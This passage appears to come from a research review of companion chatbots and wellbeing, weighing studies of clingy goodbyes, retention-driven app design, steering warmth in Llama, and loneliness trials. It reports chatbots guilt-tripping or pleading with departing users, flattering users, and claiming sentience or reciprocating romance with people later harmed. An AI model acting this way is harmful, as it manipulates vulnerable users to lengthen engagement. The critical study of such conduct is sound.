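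Many of the examples have a good innocent explanation. A model trained on human dialogue and stories, such as Chai's early chatbot, will reproduce the ways people in them respond when someone leaves. A polite host says "Leaving already?" at the door, and a guest who heard nothing like it might feel unwelcome. Lovers in romantic fiction often catch someone by the arm.

Some users also ask for this behaviour. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Games with My Heart* that the companion app Linky offers a category of "Yandere" characters, a term from Japanese comics and animation for a lover who is obsessive and sometimes violent. A jealous character would be acting out of character if it cheerfully let the user go. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas's team chose from the popular characters shown on screen, so if users like possessive characters, the sample probably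 contained many of them. In that case, the rates for those three apps partly reflect users' taste in fiction.

Role-play is a weaker explanation for Replika's behavior, because the researchers set up a new profile for each chat and still found the tactics in 31% of replies after only four exchanges. They found none in Flourish's replies, which shows that a company can build a chatbot that lets people leave without using these tactics. De Freitas and his colleagues take this as a sign that an app's purpose influences its behavior. That is plausible, but Flourish may also differ from the other apps in its underlying model and training, and the results from one app aren't enough to tell which of these differences matters.

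A company can also have commercial reasons to keep a line that began innocently. Chai's labelling rule with K = 1 counts a chatbot's message as a success if the user replies to it. The hint at something unsaid would therefore count as a success far more often than a wish for a peaceful day. A plea would also count, even if the user replied only to repeat that she was leaving.

Rauh and colleagues adopt an existing definition of a dark pattern as an interface that steers people's choices or information to the designer's benefit and at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. A clingy goodbye can therefore qualify even if the model merely copied it from a novel. This makes it easier to criticize a product, but meeting the definition doesn't show whether anyone planned the behavior.

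### Deletion screens, notifications and relationship points

Fixed text in an app is better evidence of a company's intentions than a generated reply, because somebody wrote or approved it. For example, according to a study of Reddit posts, people who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts saw a message warning that they would lose everything, including the love they had shared. A warning that deletion is permanent is useful, since people do delete things by mistake, but the appeal to love adds no information about which data will disappear. The message alone doesn't prove that the appeal changed anyone's mind.

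SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) relays a Business Insider report on "Project Omni", in which Meta and the data-labelling firm Alignerr developed chatbots that send users follow-up messages unprompted. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the project's guidelines, where the stated aim is to provide value for users and ultimately improve "re-engagement and user retention". The chatbots would draw on earlier conversations, for example by recommending a film to someone who had talked about films.

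heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* reports that Meta confirmed it was testing chatbots that send unprompted follow-up messages. A chatbot may follow up only within 14 days of a conversation that the user started, and only if the user has sent it at least five messages in that period. If the user ignores the first follow-up, the chatbot sends no more. Meta said the purpose was to let people keep exploring topics that interest them.

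Under those rules, a chatbot could write to Ana until the middle of March to ask how she is coping with the break-up. She might welcome this, but it might also bring her back to a habit she had just dropped. Either way, the count of daily active users would rise by one. Follow-up messages bring people back on another day, while clingy goodbyes lengthen the current session, so the two affect different measures.

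Companion apps go further. Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most widely used ones in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script on each app, first as a new user and later as a paying subscriber, and recorded which notifications arrived after 4 and 25 hours away from the app. Two other researchers then independently marked up the recordings. They found 276 dark patterns and disagreed about 23 of them. Many concerned prices and subscriptions, but several were designed to keep people in the app.

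Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and the user had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. It was often unclear whether a message came from a chatbot or another person. HiWaifu displayed a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the user closed a chat. It also ran a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat, so its advertising income depends more on how many chats people open than on how long each one lasts.

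Three of the apps, Replika, Linky and Paradot, reward affection, or at least time spent on it, by assigning levels to the user's relationship with a character. In Paradot, the user earns "relationship points" towards the next level, and higher levels can unlock features such as more intimacy. All three apps give users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it for switching on notifications. Role-play learned from novels can't account for these features, because someone has to design a points system.

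Towards the end of the test, the researcher told each character that she or he was about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the researcher to stay and said it valued their friendship. Linky's and Replika's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's tried to make the researcher feel mildly guilty, then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. With one message per app, these results are closer to anecdotes than to a measurement. The walk-through also covered only the first stage of use, so it can't show how the characters treat someone after months, or how ordinary users respond to the levels and rewards.

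### Closing questions and companionship benchmarks

A chatbot can also keep a conversation going less conspicuously by ending its reply with a question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines a chat log in which a user brings up the idea that an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient. The chatbot asks whether they should explore this more deeply and calls it "a huge potential angle" for AI research and philosophy. Besides inviting another message, the chatbot gives the user a reason to send one by praising the idea.

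Outside observers can't easily tell whether a chatbot's closing question is useful or only keeps the chat going. An assistant that asks how many people a recipe is for needs the answer, and a friend who asks what happened next is being kind. Meta's experiment with hearts showed that companies can change how often their chatbots ask questions, but counting the questions doesn't show which ones are useful.

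Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with rules for scoring the replies, are designed to make this kind of distinction. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on psychological theory and users' accounts to define 31 behaviours that come up in AI companionship, and wrote 368 prompts to test for them. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. In all four general-purpose models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4), replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained a boundary.

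The models differed in which sensitive topics they handled with more restraint. Kaffee and colleagues consider this a problem because users need both emotional support and boundaries. The result shows that chatbots not sold for romance also express warmth towards users. It is weak evidence of how often they do so in daily use, because the prompts deliberately raise emotional subjects. The models also date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. A reply can reinforce companionship without lengthening the chat. If a chatbot told Ana it would miss her and wished her good night, the reply would probably count as reinforcing, even though she could still end the chat and go to bed.

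*CompanionBench* (2026) distinguishes warmth from support. It tests models in extended conversations in Chinese and English, and a chatbot scores higher if it judges well when to agree with someone and when to challenge them, or if it stays with a problem instead of rushing to solve it. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the best at drawing the user into the scene. If this ranking holds up, the products with the most affectionate language offer some of the weakest support.

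### Romance, sentience claims and longer chats

Neither benchmark follows real people, so neither can show which replies come before a long conversation. Moore and colleagues could study this using chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs, many of them collected through a support group, contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, the general assistant whose April 2025 update was withdrawn. They used a language model to label every message for features such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient.

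They then estimated how much longer a conversation went on after a message with a given feature. In simplified form, the calculation is

log(messages remaining) = a + b × F + c × P

where F is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, P is how far through the conversation the message comes, and the model estimates a, b and c from the data. The feature multiplies the expected number of remaining messages by eᵇ, so a doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.69. Romantic messages, from either side, preceded conversations that went on for more than twice as long. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot had claimed to be sentient or had attached grand significance to the user's ideas.

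This doesn't show that romance prolongs chats. If a romantic message comes halfway through a chat of 200 messages and an ordinary one comes halfway through a chat of 100, then 100 messages follow the first and 50 follow the second. The calculation would give a doubling even if the first chat was always going to be long. Someone who is already attached to a chatbot is likely both to declare love and to chat for longer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could promote heavy engagement or result from it.

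In these logs, after a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. To find out whether these responses kept people talking, a follow-up study would have to vary them at random, as De Freitas's team did with responses to goodbyes.

All 19 people in the sample had come to harm, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often a romantic chat ends well. The labels matched the majority view of human readers on about 78% of the messages checked. The paper is also inconsistent on whether 15 or all 19 users expressed romantic interest.

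The logs complicate the defence that users asked for role-play. One of the 19 users began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A request for a story at the start of a chat is therefore weak evidence that the user still sees the conversation as fiction many messages later.

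## What controlled experiments found about chatbot use and wellbeing

People who chat with a bot every night and feel lonelier each month may be lonelier because of the chats, or they may chat more because they are lonely. Folk and Dunn's 2026 article in *Psychological Science* includes both possibilities in its title, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* Chat logs alone can't separate the two, but an experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots can. If the groups are large, random assignment spreads lonely, busy and recently heartbroken people about evenly among them, so a difference at the end probably comes from whatever the researchers varied.

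Random assignment doesn't protect comparisons based on what participants decide for themselves. In a trial that MIT and OpenAI published in 2025, participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum, and the trial's main finding about heavy use is based on that choice.

### Nine versions of a daily chat

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-4o and one of three tasks, for nine conditions in total. The versions were ordinary text, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and a warmer, more expressive voice. Some people got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got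 an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes. Loneliness and socialising (contact with family and friends) are familiar ideas. The third, emotional dependence, covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that harms a person's health or social life. The team then estimated how each final score varied with daily time. In simplified form, the calculation is

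final score = a + b × starting score + c × daily time + adjustments for version, task, age and gender.

The coefficient c measures how much final scores differ between people who started at the same level but chatted for different lengths of time.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time | Ten more minutes a day, if c is per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | +0.3 |
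| Socialising | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | +1.0 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.4 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the four links (p < 0.0001). Their size is harder to judge because the results section gives the coefficients without a unit. Its graphs plot each score against minutes a day, so the last column is based on the assumption that c means points per extra minute a day.

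On that reading, one more minute a day makes almost no difference. Ten more minutes would take the average participant from about five minutes to fifteen and be associated with one more point of dependence, equivalent to one step up on every question in the questionnaire. That is a substantial change, since the average after the first week was only 1.45. Loneliness would be 0.3 points higher, about two fifths of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the participants differed at the start. But if the coefficients are already in standard deviations, they are tiny. A person whose use was well above average would then be only 0.03 standard deviations lonelier, which nobody would notice.

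*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.217 between participants' total time using ChatGPT and the change in their socialising. Squaring this gives 0.047, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in how participants' socialising changed. On average, people who chatted more had a larger drop in socialising with friends and family, but the time a participant spent chatting was not enough to predict whether her socialising would drop.

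### Why the extra minutes may not be the cause

Adjusting for starting scores accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for what happened to them afterwards. If someone like Ana had joined the trial two weeks before her break-up, the break-up would have led her to chat more, feel lonelier and perhaps avoid friends, and the analysis would have attributed her loneliness to the time she spent chatting. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with isolation leading to chatbot use as well as chatbot use leading to isolation.

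Phang and colleagues also found that, in ordinary ChatGPT use, voice conversations showed emotional signs, such as a user seeking support, mostly between three and ten times as often as text conversations. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The researchers infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Unhappy people may self-select into long chats in the same way.

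Random assignment had a small effect on how long people used the chatbot each day. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Compared with text users who had spent equally long, the engaging-voice group ended less lonely (by 0.03 points) and less dependent (by 0.11). This comparison is less reliable than it looks because six minutes was typical with the engaging voice but above average with text, so it compares ordinary participants with unusually keen ones. If each extra minute of use itself raises dependence, the engaging-voice group's additional 1.8 minutes would add 0.18 points, cancelling its advantage and leaving the two groups almost level.

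The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month is better or worse than not using it. Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the study again.

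Participants also used the chatbot little, averaging 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 27.65. Ana's 180 minutes are 34 times the overall average and more than six times the heaviest user's average. On the per-minute reading, a straight line extended to three hours would predict a 17-point rise in dependence on a scale that spans only four points. The relationship must therefore flatten or change shape somewhere above half an hour, but the trial has no data on where. The usage figures are averages over a month, so a participant may well have had one very long evening, but nobody averaged close to three hours a day.

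Dropouts also make the results of the OpenAI and MIT study less certain, since only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed it. Those who left may have been bored, busy or unhappy with the chatbot, and each reason would bias the results differently. The team first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the results leave out any change during that week.

With time held equal, participants given personal questions ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06). The lower dependence fits poorly with the common worry that intimate conversation makes people dependent. However, answering a set question about gratitude may have felt like an exercise, unlike Ana's conversation at eleven at night. Phang and colleagues similarly warn that assigned tasks probably reduced emotional use.

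### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Phang and colleagues also analysed how people used ChatGPT without assigned tasks in late 2024. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, the spoken version of the service, and they followed everyone on the list from then on. About 6,000 of these users held most of their conversations in English. Software searched the conversations for emotional signs, including affection, pet names and requests for support, and no person read them.

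For most of these signs, the typical power user's rate was below 1% of conversations. Regular emotional use appeared only in the top tenth, and a few people showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. The top tenth was 600 of the 6,000 people sampled, at a time when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. These figures are not an estimate of how many users are attached to ChatGPT, because the sample excluded everyone who mainly typed.

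Given this result, a time limit on this group would mostly stop people who use ChatGPT heavily for unemotional purposes, in order to reach the small minority who use it for emotional ones. It would also miss anyone who confides in the chatbot for ten minutes a day.

Phang and colleagues followed the power users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, but they became more common in a small group. The data can't show whether the chatbot encouraged those people or something had happened in their lives. In a separate survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than ordinary voice users to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did.

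The trial had a similar minority of heavy users, who socialised clearly less and showed clear rises in dependence and problematic use. Among the top tenth by use, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Among participants who chose their own topics, small talk made up a larger share of conversation as use increased. OpenAI published these results in March 2025 and had added break reminders to ChatGPT by October.

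### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, fixed the amount of chatting and varied the chatbot's manner (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning replies that build a personal bond, for example by claiming feelings or showing investment in the user.

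The obvious way to make a chatbot warmer is to tell it to be warm. But a participant can then tell it to stop, and the experiment loses control of what she is getting. Kirk and colleagues intervened inside the model instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. The team took Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and thousands of paired replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. From these pairs they trained a further list of numbers, v, called a steering vector. Adding v at one layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. While the chatbot runs, software changes the numbers at that layer from h to

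h′ = h + λv.

The multiplier λ sets how warm or cold the chatbot is. The trials used five values: −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the model as Meta released it), 0.5 and 1 (warmest). When simulated users asked the chatbot to be more like a friend or more like a tool, steered models barely changed, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore probably also had a more flattering one, and the trials can't fully separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

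The two trials had 3,534 participants, all adults in the UK. In the repeated-exposure trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-exposure trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was, whether people discussed personal matters or British politics with it, and whether it remembered earlier sessions. They did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within one.

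After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from "boring" to "engaging" on a scale of 0 to 100. These ratings are opinions and don't measure use. In the first session, the warm versions (λ above 0) scored 11 points higher than the cold ones. The warm versions then lost 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained 0.19, so by the twentieth session the gap was about

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points.

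The gap in how much people liked the warm and cold chatbots narrowed, and more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold one more. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two versions, and that difference did not change noticeably over the month.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this split.

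The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad the conversations were over. It was six points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones, and it rose by about two points a week across all versions, more steeply the warmer the chatbot was. People with warm chatbots also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly six points. In every group, people felt less understood by the chatbot over time, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

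The team also worked out whether each participant's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the combination of less liking and more distress as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this combination for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. The estimate rises to one extra person for every 11, or nine points, for people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. The classification is based only on the direction of change, so a slight increase in distress counts the same as a large one.

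The rising distress may also reflect sadness about an ending rather than craving, since most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Another measure gives the split less support. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra unpaid time, or leave at once. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month of chatting as after one session. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, and the rates didn't differ between the warm and cold groups overall. Because the researchers set the schedule, the trial also couldn't show whether people who wanted more would have chatted more.

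Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into an emotional score and a social score. After four weeks, the gap between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations on the emotional score (margin of error ±0.05) and 0.04 on the social score (±0.06). These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month, good or bad, though a small group could still have done much worse or better than the rest.

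The null result comes from comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no chatbot. The closest substitute for a group without a chatbot is the single-exposure trial. People who had talked about their feelings for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had chatted once, while those who had discussed politics were slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. The margin of error printed for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't match it well. In the stricter comparison within the month-long trial, the emotional group ended 0.06 standard deviations below the political one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may have taken the place of a more useful activity without harming people directly.

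### Engagement as a measure of benefit

In the steering trials, participants increasingly wanted to use a warm chatbot, even as they enjoyed it less and their health stayed the same. This is a reason to doubt that engagement with such a chatbot shows it is helping. The usual argument for tracking engagement is that people return to what helps them, which seems right for a spreadsheet or a map.

A company that asked people to rate warm and cold chatbots after one conversation would find a gap nearly three times as large as after a month. A week-long test like Meta's would hardly correct this, because the warm versions would still lead by nine to ten points after five weekday sessions. A week or two is therefore probably too short to measure the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI promised to weigh.

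Of the five levels of warmth, λ = 0.5 got the highest ratings for engagingness and produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future companionship, while λ = 1 put people off. To measure warmth in real products, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, which is warmer than the unsteered Llama but below the peak at 0.5.

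If that placement is right, a company that made its chatbot a little warmer with each release, and kept the changes users liked, would have seen approval rise at every step until the chatbot reached the level that produced the most attachment. The numbers are approximate. With only five levels tested, the true peak could be some distance above or below 0.5. The scores also depend on how the scoring model defines relationship-seeking, and the sample ends in 2025.

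An enjoyable ten minutes with a chatbot is worth something even if it leaves a person's health unchanged, and few people would expect a television series to improve scores on a depression questionnaire. Participants felt slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, although this benefit also shrank over the month. And 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. But a chatbot's value as entertainment doesn't justify a company citing heavy use as evidence that its product makes lonely people better off.

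### Relief from loneliness

Chatbots have produced the best results in experiments where people report how they feel immediately after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured loneliness before and after a single session in which each participant talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the other person did and more than the videos did. It also helped more than people had expected.

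In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over seven days. A third compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic chatbot. The researchers found that feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's skill at conversation. Because asking people how lonely they are before a chat might affect their answer afterward, the researchers also repeated the main test, asking about loneliness only at the end, and found that the companion still relieved it.

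These findings are good evidence that a chat can help someone through a bad evening. But they concern how people feel around the time of the chat, and a person can feel better every night for a week and still have nobody to call at the weekend. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, describes the reductions as momentary. In Schoenberger's article on the study, the marketing professor Hermann calls it the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

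Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, looked for a more lasting change. For at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, half of their 183 participants chatted with Replika and half played New York Times word games such as Wordle. The players also typed alone in an app with rewards and prompts to subscribe, so the main difference was the conversation. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire on belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships.

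The trial was small, with 78 people left in the chatbot group and 77 in the other. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one. Three weeks with Replika is therefore unlikely to have a large effect in either direction, but it could have a modest one. Kirk and colleagues could exclude much smaller differences, but only between warm and cold chatbots.

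One difference was that on days 7 and 14 the Replika group felt more need for someone to talk to, for support and for company. They averaged about 1.95 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with less than 1.5 among the players. By day 21 the gap had gone. The chats may have made people want company, which would be welcome if they then called a friend, or they may have left an existing need unmet. The questions don't distinguish between the two.

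Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to believe that it had improved their relationships, but their scores on a social health questionnaire had not changed any more than other people's. If those scores are accurate, a company that asked its most attached users whether the product was good for their social lives would get an overly positive answer. However, the users may have noticed something that the questionnaire didn't measure.

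*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. The conditions were not quite equal, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. The review also describes a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students who did not. An app built for wellbeing may work differently from one built for romance, just as Flourish differed from the other apps in how it answered goodbyes.

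Two further reports are favourable but harder to assess. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study that compared Replika users with people who had access to counselling and went to events on mental health. The two groups were about equally lonely at the start, and the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious one, three and five months later. This is strong evidence if people were assigned to Replika at random, since the comparison group had real support and five months is a long time for a trial of this kind, but it is much weaker if the users volunteered for the chatbot.

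In the other report, students in South Korea used a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks. Their loneliness fell by an average of 15% and their social anxiety by 18%, according to ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, changes like these mean little without a comparison group.

| Experiment | Duration | Compared with | Result |
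|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Other versions of ChatGPT, no group without a chatbot | More daily time went with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socialising |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions of the same chatbot | More separation distress, no difference in health |
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | One session | Another person, videos, doing nothing | Less loneliness, on a par with talking to a person |
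| De Freitas and colleagues, longer study | 7 days | A control group | Less loneliness, consistently over the week |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Texting trial | Daily texting | A randomly chosen peer | Less relief than from the peer |
| College wellbeing study | 6 weeks | Students without the app | Better wellbeing |
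| Five-month Replika study | Follow-ups at 1, 3 and 5 months | Counselling access and health events | Less loneliness and social anxiety |

Some of the disagreement comes from when researchers questioned participants. A person can feel relief just after a chat and be just as lonely three weeks later. What the chatbot was compared with matters as much. It did better than videos, about as well as word games and worse than regular texting with a peer, which suggests that its effect depends on what it replaces. An hour with a chatbot may well do someone good if they would otherwise have spent the evening watching clips alone, but it may take the place of something better if they would have called their sister. Such losses could build up over months, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through a decline in human contact.

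## What studies of long-term and heavy users found

Most of the trials lasted a month or less, but some people talk to the same characters for years. For *Living with AI Companions*, released in September 2026, researchers from Stanford and three other universities surveyed 1,182 adults who used Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about twelve months later. They didn't assign anyone to a chatbot or a daily amount of use, so the study is worse than the trials at showing cause and effect.

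### A year on Character.AI

The participants lived in the United States and had used the service for more than a month, about half of them for over a year. Both surveys asked about three aspects of use. Interaction intensity combines time per day with six other answers, such as whether chatting had become part of the daily routine and whether the person would be sorry to lose the characters. Someone who chats for twenty minutes a day and would be very sorry to lose the characters can therefore score higher than someone who chats for two hours out of boredom. The other two aspects are companionship use (how far people treat the characters as company) and self-disclosure (how readily they tell the characters personal things). Wellbeing is the average of six answers about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others, each on a seven-point scale.

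The team proposed two ways in which chatbot use might lower wellbeing. The first is sustained engagement, in which people who use chatbots intensively at the start still do so a year later, and this continued use is associated with lower wellbeing. The second is displacement, in which chatting takes up time people would otherwise spend with others, so they lose the benefit of that company.

People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start were still 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later, other things equal. They also later used the characters more for companionship (0.32) and confided in them more (0.28). Among the 331 people who were still chatting at the second survey, the number who described a companion-like relationship rose from 173 to 217.

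The links with wellbeing are much weaker. The figures below are in standard deviations, and those in the first and last rows are not statistically significant.

| Link | Intensity | Companionship use | Self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at the start and wellbeing a year later, directly | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| The same, by way of continued use | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Later use and time spent with people | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
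| Later use and later wellbeing, by way of time with people | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Later use and later wellbeing, directly | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The indirect figures are products of two links. More intense users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (about 0.14), which gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

An indirect effect of −0.03 is tiny, equal to about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, given the spread of answers in the second survey. The first row compares people whose use was the same at the second survey. On these figures, someone who had chatted intensively and then cut down would not be noticeably worse off because of the earlier months.

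### Problems with the displacement result

Lower in-person contact accounts for a little over a quarter of the link between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing. The coefficient is −0.02 for the part explained by time with people and −0.06 for the rest. The −0.06 narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show it is zero. The coefficients therefore don't support the study's summary, which says that lower in-person contact "mainly" explains the links between chatbot use and wellbeing.

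Displacement also means that one activity has pushed out another, but the team asked about time with people only in the second survey, so the data can't show whether a participant's social life shrank during the year or had always been quiet. Half of the wellbeing questions concern loneliness, belonging and support, so people who see more of others will tend to score higher almost by definition.

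The researchers also had to assume the order of events, because later use, time with people and later wellbeing all came from the same questionnaire. They tried to address this by simulating each person's use at points between the two surveys, using a weighted average of their two answers. The link between use and wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as more weight went to the first survey, where the reported use clearly came before later wellbeing.

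Of the 743 people who did not return for the second survey, about 700 had left Prolific, the website through which the team recruited, so most of the dropout probably had little to do with chatbots. Even so, each standard deviation of extra intensity at the start was associated with about 37% lower odds of returning, and happier people were also less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but these figures do not by themselves show a decline over the year, because the first covers everyone and the second only those who came back. The team corrected its models for dropout using measured characteristics, which may not remove all of the bias.

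The loss of intense users most limits what the analysis can show about heavy use. The analysis also fits straight lines, which assume that each step up in use matters as much as the last, so it can't show whether half an hour a day is harmless but three hours is harmful.

### Loneliness as cause and as effect

Suppose a student called Lea moves to a distant university in September, knows nobody there, and begins talking to a chatbot character in the evenings because she is lonely. In November some people on her corridor invite her out, but she stays in to continue the story. By March they have stopped inviting her, she is lonelier than in September, and she chats for two hours a night. A survey in March would record a lonely heavy user. It would record the same if nobody had ever invited her out and the chats had not made her lonelier, or if she had arrived with plenty of friends and lost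 them because of the chatbot.

Two equations separate the directions. For one person, from one month to the next,

loneliness next month = a × loneliness now + b × chatting now
chatting next month = c × chatting now + d × loneliness now.

If b is above zero, chatting makes people lonelier. If d is above zero, loneliness makes people chat more, which is reverse causation if the chatbot is being blamed for the loneliness. Both can be true, in which case chatting and loneliness increase each other. A single survey can't estimate either number because it doesn't follow people into the next month.

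The Character.AI study has a model close to the first equation, with wellbeing in place of loneliness, but none like the second. Its models of later use include earlier use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the service, but not how people felt at the start, so they can't show whether unhappy users went on to chat more.

Other work suggests that the effect runs in both directions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers, by Dong and colleagues, which found that chatbot use increased loneliness and loneliness increased use. However, many papers in this field can't separate the two effects. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a one-time survey of 404 people in which longer typical sessions were associated with problematic use, which was in turn associated with greater loneliness. The interpretation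 is that long sessions lead to problematic use, which leads to loneliness. The same answers would also fit if lonely people lose control of their use and their sessions grow longer as a result.

Monthly surveys over a year or more would let researchers check whether Lea becomes lonelier after a month in which she chatted more than she usually does, and whether she chats more after a month in which she was lonelier than usual. Comparing her with herself rules out explanations based on fixed differences between people, such as shyness, but not events such as a break-up that changes both her loneliness and her chatting in the same week.

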